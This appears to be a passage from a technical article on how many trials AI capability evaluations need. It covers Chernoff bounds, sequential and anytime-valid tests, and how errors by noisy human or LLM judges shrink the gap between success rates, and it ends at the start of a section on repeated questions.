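With the same gap of 0.1, Chernoff's bound gave 597 trials for success rates of 0.45 and 0.55, but only 102 for 0.01 and 0.11. Both true numbers are lower. The bell-curve approximation gives 268 for the first pair, and exact sums give 56 for the second, with a cut-off of three successes.

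The Hellinger divergence explains the difference. Since √p1 − √p0 equals Δ/(√p1 + √p0), and the same trick works for the failure rates, the divergence is exactly

H² = (Δ²/2) × [1/(√p1 + √p0)² + 1/(√(1 − p1) + √(1 − p0))²]

If the gap is small and both rates are close to some middling value p, the two denominators are close to 4p and 4(1 − p), and the formula becomes Δ²/(8p(1 − p)). The Chernoff information is then almost the same, so with δ as the limit on each error rate,

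n ≈ 8p(1 − p) ln(1/δ) / Δ²

At p = ½ this is Hoeffding's formula.

If the incapable rate is zero, p1 equals Δ, and the first denominator is also Δ. One factor of Δ cancels, and the Hellinger divergence is about Δ/2. The Chernoff information is −ln(1 − Δ), or about Δ, and so

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / Δ

If an incapable configuration never succeeds, halving the gap between the capable and incapable success rates only doubles the number of trials needed, instead of quadrupling it. This is because a single success rules out a rate of zero, so the evaluator only needs to run enough trials for a capable configuration to succeed once.

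For other low rates, when p0 is much smaller than the gap Δ, the first denominator is close to Δ and the number of trials grows roughly as 1/Δ. When p0 is much larger than Δ, that denominator is close to 4p0 and the number of trials grows as p0/Δ². The table gives the number of trials, calculated from Chernoff information, for error rates of at most 5%.

| Gap | Incapable rate of 0 | Incapable rate of 0.01 | Rates centered on 0.5 |
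|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 102 | 597 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 270 | 2,394 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 1,087 | 14,976 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 3,429 | 59,912 |

Making the gap ten times smaller multiplies the number of trials by about 10 in the first column and 100 in the last. In the middle column the factor is 34, because the gap starts out much larger than the incapable rate and ends up equal to it.

Evaluators can reduce the number of trials they need by designing tasks that systems can't pass by guessing. Suppose a system knows the answers to a quarter of the questions on a test and guesses the rest. If each question has five options, it will get 40% right, while a system that knows nothing will get 20%, and telling them apart takes 60 trials. If the evaluator removes the options and neither system can guess the answers, the rates become 25% and zero. Eleven trials are then enough, since a system with a rate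 of 25% has a 4% chance of failing them all.

### When a capable system is unlikely

So far both error rates have had the same limit. Suppose the evaluator thinks, before the test, that the configuration has only a 1% chance of being capable. Of 10,000 such configurations, 100 are capable, and a test with 5% error rates passes 95 of them. It also passes 495 of the 9,900 incapable ones, so only 16% of its "capable" verdicts are right. The evaluator would make fewer mistakes by skipping the test and always answering "incapable", which is wrong 1% of the time rather than 5%.

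The best test still uses the likelihood ratio, but the cut-off rises from 1 to 99, because the results have to outweigh odds of 99 to 1. With rates of 0.2 and 0.4, each success doubles the ratio, so even six successes in six trials raise it only to 64, and a test with six or fewer trials can't change the evaluator's conclusion. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that this can happen on a large scale. They show that when the prior odds are uneven, doing very slightly better than the obvious guess may take almost as many trials as doing much better.

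Without any trials, the evaluator could achieve an overall error rate of 1%. Reducing it to 0.1% takes 119 trials with a cut-off of 40 successes, according to exact sums. The false alarm rate is then 0.035%, the miss rate is 6.4%, and 96% of "capable" verdicts are right.

Pensia and colleagues worked out the minimum number of trials, up to constant factors, for any two distributions that are not too far apart. Let q be the prior probability of the less likely hypothesis, and let η be the overall error rate the evaluator will accept. Always choosing the likelier hypothesis gives an error rate of q, so a test is worth running only if η is smaller than q. The minimum number of trials then follows one of three rules.

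- If η is between q/100 and q/4, the number is proportional to q ln(1/q) divided by the information that one trial provides about which hypothesis is true.
- If η is between q² and q/100, the number is ln(q/η) times the number for an easier problem, in which the prior is less lopsided and the evaluator accepts an error rate of a quarter of the smaller prior.
- If η is below q², the number is proportional to ln(1/η)/H², and the prior no longer matters.

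The first rule compares the uncertainty a test must remove with the most that one trial can remove. An evaluator who thinks there is a 1% chance that a configuration is capable starts with 0.056 units of uncertainty, measured with natural logarithms, and must reduce this to 0.008 for an error rate of 0.1%. With success rates of 0.2 and 0.4, one trial removes at most 0.00103 units, so the test needs at least 47 trials. The true number is 119, but Pensia and colleagues prove that the true number is never more than a fixed multiple of such a limit. The second rule comes from splitting the trials into batches, running a weaker test on each and taking a majority vote, which is nearly as good as the best test.

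Kazemi and colleagues later replaced the three rules with one formula. For η up to q/16, the number of trials is between half and twice

γ ln(q/η) / ln(1/A), with γ = ln((1 − q)/η) / (ln((1 − q)/η) + ln(q/η))

where A is the overlap with weight γ on the less likely rate and 1 − γ on the other. For rates of 0.2 and 0.4, even prior odds and an overall error rate of 1%, this gives a range of 40 to 159 trials. The bell curve gives 108.

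The number of trials needed can depend heavily on which hypothesis is unlikely. Pensia and colleagues illustrate this with success rates of 0 and ε. Suppose ε is 0.1, the unlikely hypothesis has prior probability q, and the evaluator accepts an overall error rate of q/10. If the capable rate is the unlikely one, the evaluator needs 22 trials, however small q is. Any success proves that the configuration is capable, whatever the prior odds, so the evaluator only needs enough trials that a capable configuration would fail all of them less than a tenth of the time.

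If the incapable rate is the unlikely one, the test needs 66 trials when q is 1%, 88 when q is 0.1% and 110 when q is 0.01%. No result can prove that a configuration's success rate is zero. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 0.9, so the evaluator needs many failures to overcome a strong expectation that the configuration is capable. Swapping which rate is unlikely therefore changes the number of trials by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/q.

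The asymmetry is much weaker away from zero. In the running example, bringing the overall error rate down to 0.1% takes 119 trials if the capable rate has a prior of 1%, and 126 if the incapable rate does. Bruno and colleagues give the general rule for a test in which one error rate stays fixed while the other becomes very small. Each tenfold cut in the false alarm rate takes about ln(10)/D(p1‖p0) more trials, and each tenfold cut in the miss rate takes about ln(10)/D(p0‖p1). These come to 22 and 25 trials for rates of 0.2 and 0.4, and to 14 and 28 for rates of 0.01 and 0.11.

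The same theory applies to evaluators who would rather not state a prior. Pensia and colleagues show that a test limiting false alarms to α and misses to β needs the same number of trials, up to a constant factor, as a test that assumes a prior probability of α/(α + β) that the configuration is capable. Allowing 0.1% false alarms and 5% misses therefore corresponds to assuming a 2% chance that the configuration is capable.

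An evaluator who doubts that a system is capable should therefore choose tasks on which an incapable system almost never succeeds, because extra protection against false alarms takes few additional trials on such tasks. But a single success is conclusive only if an incapable system's success rate is zero. If an incapable system succeeds at a rate of 0.01 and a capable one at 0.11, each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 11. Overcoming odds of 99 to 1 against capability then takes at least two successes, and more if there are many failures among them.

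## Stopping a test early

Separating a success rate of 0.2 from one of 0.4 takes 60 trials if the evaluator fixes the number beforehand. If a configuration succeeds in 15 of the first 20, running the other 40 looks like a waste of money. An evaluator can stop early and still control both error rates, but only with a rule designed for early stopping.

### Why repeated checks raise the false alarm rate

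Suppose the evaluator runs up to 60 trials, applies the ordinary 5% test after each one, and declares the system capable at the first significant result. Two successes in the first two trials are enough, since an incapable configuration does this 4% of the time. A configuration that doesn't can still pass later with 3 successes in 4 trials, 4 in 7 or 5 in 10. By exact calculation, 8% of incapable configurations pass by the tenth trial and 17% by the sixtieth. If the evaluator tested only once, after all 60 trials, 4.3% would pass.

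Each check is another chance for a lucky run of results to end the test, and the evaluator then never sees the later trials that would have pulled the score back down. Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches 100% as the checks continue.

Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, used simulations to measure how repeated checking affects tests of agent skills (files of instructions that an AI agent reads before a task). When a standard test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% was repeated after every result, it approved useless skills 20% to 34.5% of the time. Repeating it only after every ten results still gave a rate of 9.7% to 19.9%.

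One remedy is to plan the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from clinical trials to do this. The test is run in batches, with the same cut-off at every check, set high enough that the overall false alarm rate across all checks is 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that allows a check after every trial. The evaluator keeps a running sum of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. With rates of 0.2 and 0.4, a success adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the sum and a failure adds ln 0.75, or −0.29. The evaluator calls the configuration capable when the sum reaches an upper limit, calls it incapable when the sum reaches a lower limit, and otherwise runs another trial. The limits are

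upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α)

lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

With both error rates at 5%, these are ln 19 and −ln 19, or plus and minus 2.94.

The upper limit works because any sequence of results that ends there is at least 19 times as probable under the capable rate as under the incapable one. A capable configuration ends there about 95% of the time, so an incapable one does so at most about 5% of the time. The same argument limits how often a capable configuration ends at the lower limit and is missed. The sum usually jumps slightly past a limit, so the two error rates may differ a little from the planned ones, but together they never exceed 10%.

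Solving for the number of successes turns the limits into two parallel lines. After n trials, the evaluator stops and judges the system capable if it has succeeded at least 0.293n + 3.002 times, or incapable if it has succeeded at most 0.293n − 3.002 times.

| Trials so far | Successes needed to stop with "capable" | Successes at or below which to stop with "incapable" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | none |
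| 11 | 7 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 2 |
| 30 | 12 | 5 |
| 60 | 21 | 14 |

The quickest possible verdicts come after five straight successes or eleven straight failures.

The average length of the test is roughly the average final sum divided by the average change per trial. For an incapable configuration, the sum changes by an average of −0.092 per trial (0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.288). It ends at the lower limit 95% of the time and at the upper limit 5% of the time, so the average final sum is −2.65 and the test takes about 29 trials. For a capable configuration, the sum rises by an average of 0.105 per trial and the test takes about 25. The true averages are a few trials higher because the sum can jump past the limits. A fixed test needs 54 trials by the bell-curve approximation.

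*A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) gives exact formulas for pairs of success rates centered on one half. For rates of 0.45 and 0.55, the evaluator stops when successes and failures differ by 15. Each error rate is 4.7%, and the test takes 136 trials on average, about half the 268 trials a fixed-length test needs. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low has a shorter average length at either of the two success rates.

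### Rates in between, and a cap on trials

The test is proven optimal only when the true rate is one of the two rates it compares. When the true rate lies between them, successes and failures nearly cancel in the running sum, so the test takes longer to reach a verdict. In the running example, this effect is strongest at a rate of 0.293, where the same approximation gives an average length of about 43 trials and either verdict is about equally likely. For the pair centered on one half, a configuration with a rate of 0.5 takes 225 trials on average. Single runs can last much longer because the test has no maximum length.

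*Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) makes the usual argument that if the capable rate is the smallest that matters in practice, a wrong verdict on a rate just below it does little harm. But readers can easily read too much into the verdict. The blog post *Wrangling Evals* describes a simulation of Wald's test with rates of 0.5 and 0.8 on five models. The test reached a verdict on each within 7 to 16 runs, although three of the models had true rates between those two (0.52, 0.6 and 0.75). The post contrasts this with the 1,615 to 9,578 runs needed to measure each model's accuracy to within one percentage point, but that is a much harder task. A test with a fixed number of runs would need only about 25 to choose between 0.5 and 0.8.

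Most evaluators have a limited budget, so they must cap the number of trials. If they call every unfinished test "incapable", the cap can't add false alarms, but it does add misses. According to *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018), one capped version of Wald's test has a power of only 74% where a fixed test has 80%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a system for checking whether an update has made an AI agent worse, instead allows a third verdict, "inconclusive". This is more informative for an evaluator who can act on it, such as by paying for more trials.

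### Evidence that is valid whenever the test stops

E-values let an evaluator stop a test at an unplanned time, such as when the money runs out, or continue it after a promising result. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

The likelihood ratio in the running example is an e-value, and it behaves like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1, which doubles after each success and shrinks by a quarter after each failure. If the success rate is 0.2, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the bet is fair and no stopping rule can make it profitable on average. Even a gambler who stops at $20 has at most $1 on average, so by Markov's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. At success rates below 0.2, the bet loses money on average, so the same limit holds.

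The evaluator can therefore look at the results at any time, stop for any reason, and reject the incapable rate if the money has ever reached $20. The assumed capable rate affects only how fast the money grows. If the true rate is 0.3, the bet designed for 0.4 takes around 460 trials to reach $20, while a bet designed for 0.3 takes around 110. Since the evaluator doesn't know the true rate, the test Chettupalli and Dingari recommend spreads the stake over many bets. In an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, an earlier version of their test approved two helpful skills after 28 and 52 tasks. A separate rule for hopeless cases ended the tests of placebo skills after 186 to 209 tasks.

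The same bets can produce a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each trial. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true success rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has this guarantee only when it is computed once, at a time fixed in advance. To build the sequence, the evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible success rate and discards a rate once the bet against it reaches $20. The remaining rates form the interval.

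This also solves the problem of rates that fall between the two being tested. If the interval is 0.22 to 0.37 when the budget runs out, the evaluator can report that the rate is above 0.2 and below 0.4 instead of having to choose one of them.

These guarantees do not cover repeated attempts at the test. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, a useless skill resubmitted 20 times passed a valid test at least once 42.4% of the time. Dividing the permitted error rate among the attempts reduced this to 2.4%.

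### How much early stopping saves

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies Wald's test to claims that a model's success rate is below a safety threshold. It finds that when the capability is truly absent, Wald's test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials.

The number of trials saved by stopping early depends on the two success rates. With an incapable rate of 0.01 and a capable rate of 0.11, Wald's test needs about 33 trials on average for an incapable configuration, about 40% fewer than the 56 a fixed test needs. With an incapable rate of zero and a capable rate of 0.1, it saves no trials on an incapable configuration, because ruling out the capable rate still takes 29 failures in a row. It saves trials only on capable configurations, where the first success ends the test after about 10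 trials on average.

Stopping early can also save more than half of the trials. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points with a fixed test takes about 100 runs per scenario, so a suite of 50 scenarios can cost $25,000 to $75,000 with expensive agents. He expected Wald's test to halve the number of runs, but reports a 78% reduction in experiments. A reduction that large is plausible if the agents' true success rates were well outside the two rates the test compares. In the running example, a configuration that never succeeds fails the test after 11 trials instead of 54.

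Other methods stop when an estimate is precise enough, and evaluators should read their reported savings with more care. Wang and colleagues prove that measuring a success rate to within ε, with an error probability of δ and checks along the way, takes a number of trials proportional to

(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε)) / ε²

Checking repeatedly adds to the formula a double logarithm, which grows very slowly. They also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor unless it uses more information about the scores. But the constant matters in practice. Their proof guarantees a precision of 0.01 with 95% confidence only after about 709,000 trials, while a test with the number of trials fixed in advance needs 18,445 by Hoeffding's inequality.

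Cer-Eval, a practical method, reduces the number of questions needed by sorting them into groups on which the model scores similarly. Scores within a group vary little, so a few questions are enough to estimate its average. After each result, Cer-Eval regroups the questions and picks the next one from the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, it needed 30% to 40% fewer questions on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, when the permitted error was 1.5 times that of the full benchmark. On AlpacaEval, which compares written answers, it needed 10% fewer. But a fixed test planned for that larger error would need only 1/1.5², or 44%, of the questions, which is 56% fewer. Cer-Eval is therefore useful mainly to evaluators who can't choose the precision in advance.

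Cer-Eval's 95% guarantee is also in doubt. *CELEUS* (2026) points out that Cer-Eval uses the same results to form the groups and calculate the intervals, which its proof does not account for. In an artificial test designed to expose the problem, the final interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of at most 5%. Wang and colleagues saw no such misses in their own experiments.

CELEUS combines e-values with a small language model that predicts which answers will be wrong. It needed 3,242 questions to narrow the interval on MMLU to a total width of 0.05, while a plain e-value method needed 8,144. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that width for a fixed test of 2,952 questions. If the evaluator knows the required width beforehand, a test that can be stopped at any time can therefore need more questions than a fixed one.

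The same caution applies to the 80% saving that Arviv and colleagues report for 206 models that process images and text, because they compare a run that stops at a precision of ±2.5 percentage points with a run of the whole benchmark, which is more precise. Their comparisons of two models are better evidence for stopping early, since the evaluator can't know the gap between the models' scores in advance. When the gap was more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions, but when it was below 1.2 points, the method typically needed the full benchmark.

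*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops a test when a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with prior assumptions, is narrow enough. In nine experiments with about 2,000 planned trials each, it removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the average score by at most 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a rule is risky for rare capabilities because a long run of failures narrows the interval before the first success has had time to appear. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop.

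The order of the questions also matters when a test can stop early. If the easy ones come first, a weak system may pass before it reaches a hard one, so Pilditch recommends shuffling them. Evaluators who run trials in parallel have a similar problem if successes finish sooner than failures. Chettupalli and Dingari therefore count results in the order they assigned beforehand rather than the order of arrival.

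Stopping a test on good results also inflates the measured success rate. In the running example, a "capable" verdict after 25 trials requires at least 11 successes, so the measured rate will be at least 44% even if the true rate is 40%. Chettupalli and Dingari recommend reporting mainly the lower end of the confidence sequence, or continuing the trials after the verdict to get a better estimate.

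## How random errors in single trials shrink the gap

An AI agent may fail a task because it picked an unlucky word, a website timed out or the grader misread its answer. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, lists random sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of this variation. If every trial uses a fresh question, a yes/no result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p) whatever makes it random, so evaluators don't need extra trials to average out these sources separately.

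Two systems can have the same success rate of 0.4 for different reasons. One knows the answers to 40% of the questions in a large bank and always answers a given question the same way. The other has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. If the evaluator draws a new question for each trial, both systems succeed with probability 0.4 every time, so their results look alike. The variance of each trial is 0.24 for both. The first system's variance is all question variance, which comes from differences between questions, while the second's is all answer variance, which comes from the system's own inconsistency.

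Most systems are somewhere in between. Let r be the success rate on a particular question, so that the average of r over all questions is p. The answer variance is the average of r(1 − r), which is p minus the average of r². The question variance is the average of r² minus p². The two add up to p − p², or p(1 − p), so for a given p, a system with more answer variance must have less question variance.

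Noise can therefore raise the number of trials needed only by moving the two success rates closer together or by making trials depend on one another, as may happen when an evaluator asks the same question repeatedly. Randomness that the evaluator already allowed for when choosing p0 and p1 requires no extra trials, but grading errors and lucky guesses do if the evaluator based those rates on true successes alone.

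### Flipped results

Suppose a grader flips each result with probability η, so that some successes count as failures and some failures as successes. A configuration can then get a recorded success by succeeding and receiving the right grade, or by failing and receiving the wrong one:

recorded rate = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

The term η is the same for capable and incapable configurations, so the gap shrinks from Δ to (1 − 2η)Δ. Hoeffding's formula divides by the square of the gap, and so

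n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ((1 − 2η)²Δ²)

In the running example, with rates of 0.2 and 0.4 and error rates of at most 5%, the evaluator needs 150 trials if the grader is perfect, 235 if it flips 10% of results, 417 if it flips 20% and 3,745 if it flips 40%. If it flips 50%, the recorded results no longer depend on the true ones, so no number of trials is enough.

### False passes and false fails

Few graders make both kinds of mistake equally often. Let f be the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the grader passes a failed attempt, and let g be the false-negative rate, which is the probability that it fails a successful one. Then

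recorded rate = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − g)p

The gap shrinks to (1 − f − g)Δ, and the number of trials required by Hoeffding's inequality grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f − g)². Statisticians call 1 − f − g Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the answers. The table shows how various error rates affect the running example.

| Grading errors | Recorded rates | Trials (Hoeffding) | Trials (bell curve) |
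|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 and 0.40 | 150 | 54 |
| 20% of successes fail | 0.16 and 0.32 | 235 | 74 |
| 10% of all results flip | 0.26 and 0.42 | 235 | 92 |
| 20% of failures pass | 0.36 and 0.52 | 235 | 102 |
| 20% of all results flip | 0.32 and 0.44 | 417 | 175 |
| 30% of failures pass, 10% of successes fail | 0.42 and 0.54 | 417 | 185 |

Hoeffding's formula gives the same number of trials for false passes as for false fails because it depends only on the gap. By the bell-curve calculation, false passes require more trials here, since they push both pass rates up towards one half, where results vary most.

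The difference between wrongly failing a success and wrongly passing a failure matters most when an incapable system never succeeds. With a perfect grader, 29 trials can separate a success rate of 0.1 from zero, because a single success proves that the rate is above zero. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of successes, 29 trials are still enough. If it wrongly passes 1% of failures, one recorded success is no longer proof. By exact calculation, the evaluator then needs 56 trials and at least three recorded successes to call the system capable. Evaluators who test for rare capabilities should therefore have a person check every recorded success, which takes little work because there are few of them.

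Lucky guesses are also false passes. On a multiple-choice test with k options, blind guessing makes f equal to 1/k and leaves g at zero. Hoeffding's number rises by a factor of 1.6 with five options, 1.8 with four and 4 with two. The number of trials actually needed rises by more if the incapable system knows nothing, as in the earlier example, where five options raised it from 11 to 60. A system may also do better than guess blindly. If it can rule out two of the five options without knowing the answer, its f is 1/3.

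The error rates of AI graders, which researchers usually call judges, vary widely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which makes J 0.84. With a grader this good, the running example would need 213 trials instead of 150. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge used on agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a grader missed four fifths of successes in single trials but gave no false passes, the number of trials needed would rise from 150 to 3,745 by Hoeffding's inequality and from 54 to 370 by the bell curve.

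### A cut-off in the wrong place

More trials can make up for random errors if the evaluator knows the error rates. Otherwise, the evaluator will also put the cut-off in the wrong place, which more trials can't fix.

In the running example, the cut-off is a success share of 0.3. If the grader flips 20% of results, an incapable configuration has a recorded rate of 0.32, so it passes about 73% of the time with 150 trials and about 95% of the time with 1,500. If the grader flips only 10%, the recorded rate is 0.26, and the configuration passes about 15% of the time with 150 trials and less often with more. The recorded rate equals the cut-off when the grader flips one result in six, and above that flip rate, more trials make an incapable configuration more likely to pass.

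Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. This judge overstates every true score below 75% and understates every score above it. With 1,000 graded answers, ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the errors canceled. In the running example, this judge would record a rate of 0.42 for an incapable configuration, higher than a capable configuration's true rate.

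The remedy is to move the cut-off from c on the true scale to f + (1 − f − g)c on the recorded scale, so 0.3 becomes 0.48 with this judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this formula to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of answers that people have also graded, then make the threshold stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In their simulations, with 100 human grades and 10,000 AI grades, every practical method wrongly failed acceptable models more often than an ideal test that used the judge's exact error rates.

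### Correcting the score

Evaluators who want to report a success rate can turn the formula around:

estimated true rate = (recorded share − f) / (1 − f − g)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It removes the bias, but dividing by J also magnifies the random error. Chen, Lu and colleagues show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that when f and g are known, the information in each AI grade about the true rate is proportional to J². A test on corrected scores therefore needs as many trials as a test on raw scores with the right cut-off.

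The correction can also fail completely when the judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects, although people confirmed 23. With no reported defects, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's measured error rates.

Estimating f and g takes human grades, which may be more useful for grading the trials directly. Suppose Lee and colleagues' simulated judge grades an unlimited number of trials in the running example, and people check 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones to measure its errors. The uncertainty in f and g alone leaves a false alarm rate of about 5%. A person could do as well by grading 60 trials without an AI judge.

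Lee and colleagues calculated when the judge helps, for a fixed number of human grades. If the error rates f and g are equal, both must be below about 15%. Even at 10%, the judge helps only if the true score is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough to help. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

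The calculation changes if an evaluator can measure f and g once and reuse them for many models. This is safe only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw grades of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. With separate error rates for each model, the corrected interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

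Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is more optimistic about comparing a model with itself before and after further training. He argues that a judge's biases cancel if they stay the same. The formula for the recorded rate partly supports him. If the error rates are constant, f drops out of the difference and the recorded change has the right direction, but it is only J times the true size. Fiedler's result is a reason to check that the error rates are constant, especially when comparing two unrelated models.

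Checking that an LLM judge agrees closely with people is not enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* found in simulations that a standard test could report a nonexistent difference 37% of the time even when the judge scored 0.81 on Cohen's kappa. Scores above 0.8 on this measure of agreement conventionally count as almost perfect.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this problem limits benchmarks. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5. Each judge favoured some systems more than the other judges did, and asking more questions does not average out these preferences. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was still 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, while the median improvement in 60 published comparisons was only 0.28 points. The panel included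 a deliberately weak judge, so these limits are higher than they would be with current judges only. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, their preferences for particular systems almost disappeared, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can remove that bias by showing each pair in both orders.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require f and g. The evaluator takes the average AI grade over many answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that people have also graded. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's correction. For a tuned version of the method, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives the number of human grades that the combination is worth as

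h / (1 − ρ²(1 − h/N))

where h is the number of human grades, N is the total number of answers and ρ is the correlation between human and AI grades. With 50 human grades among 1,000 answers, the combination is worth 81 human grades if ρ² is 0.4 and 116 if it is 0.6. For Lee and colleagues' simulated judge and a true rate of 0.3, ρ² is about 0.3, so even unlimited AI grades would save only about 30% of the human ones.

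Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference, though more precise, becomes biased if the true success rate differs between the human-graded sample and the test, while Rogan and Gladen's correction does not. An evaluator who can have people grade a random sample of each configuration's answers should normally use prediction-powered inference. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) propose a third method, which estimates the success rate and the judge's error rates together while keeping the error rates within plausible limits. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, or up to 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The reductions were largest when there were few human grades.

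### Why rescoring fails and regrading can help

No formula can recover the information that grading errors destroy, because processing the results alone can't make any two hypotheses easier to tell apart. This theorem is called the data processing inequality.

The overlap between the hypotheses shows why. Let x be the true result of a trial, y the recorded one, and W(y|x) the probability that the grader turns x into y. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for each y,

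√(P0(y) P1(y)) ≥ Σₓ W(y|x) √(P0(x) P1(x))

where P0 and P1 are the probabilities under the incapable and capable rates. For each x, the values of W(y|x) add up to 1, so summing over y shows that the recorded results overlap at least as much as the true ones. In the running example the Hellinger divergence, which is 1 minus the overlap, falls from 0.0243 per trial to 0.0144 if the grader flips 10% of results and to 0.0077 if it flips 20%. Rescaling or regrouping the recorded scores is a further round of processing, so it can't raise the divergence again.

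*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the theorem to safety tests and draws the same conclusion about relabelling and aggregating results. But an evaluator who regrades the original answers collects new information. If the new grader uses a different standard, such as counting borderline answers as harmful, the success rates change, and the evaluator has to choose p0 and p1 again.

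Grading every answer several times and taking the majority verdict helps if the errors are independent. If a grader errs 20% of the time, the majority of three gradings is wrong 10.4% of the time. In the running example, grading three times lowers the number of trials from Hoeffding's inequality from 417 to 239 but raises the number of gradings from 417 to 717. This saves money only if an attempt costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a grading, as it usually does for an agent that works for hours.

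Some judges often contradict themselves. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each pair of good answers 50 times, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. It took 11 gradings for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Other judges are much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent reports eight times each, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Neither result shows how often the majority was right.

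*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared the majority of a judge's repeated gradings with human grades on whether a summary was faithful to an article. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Using the majority of three gradings instead of a single grading raised it from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for a DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3. If Qwen's errors had been independent and equally common in both directions, its accuracy would have risen to about 89%. Since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, Qwen's actual improvement would lower Hoeffding's number in the running example only from 434 to 400, while the total number of gradings would nearly triple.

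Using different models as judges helps less than using independent judges would, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test of three language models on 84 items that a judging model had got wrong with high confidence. The three models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli estimated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, of which the last four judges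 contributed only 0.2.

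## More questions or more answers to each question

An evaluator who has 30 questions and enough money for 150 answers can ask each question five times, or find another 120 questions and ask all 150 once. Repeating a question averages out the system's inconsistency but not the differences in difficulty between questions.

### What repeated answers average out

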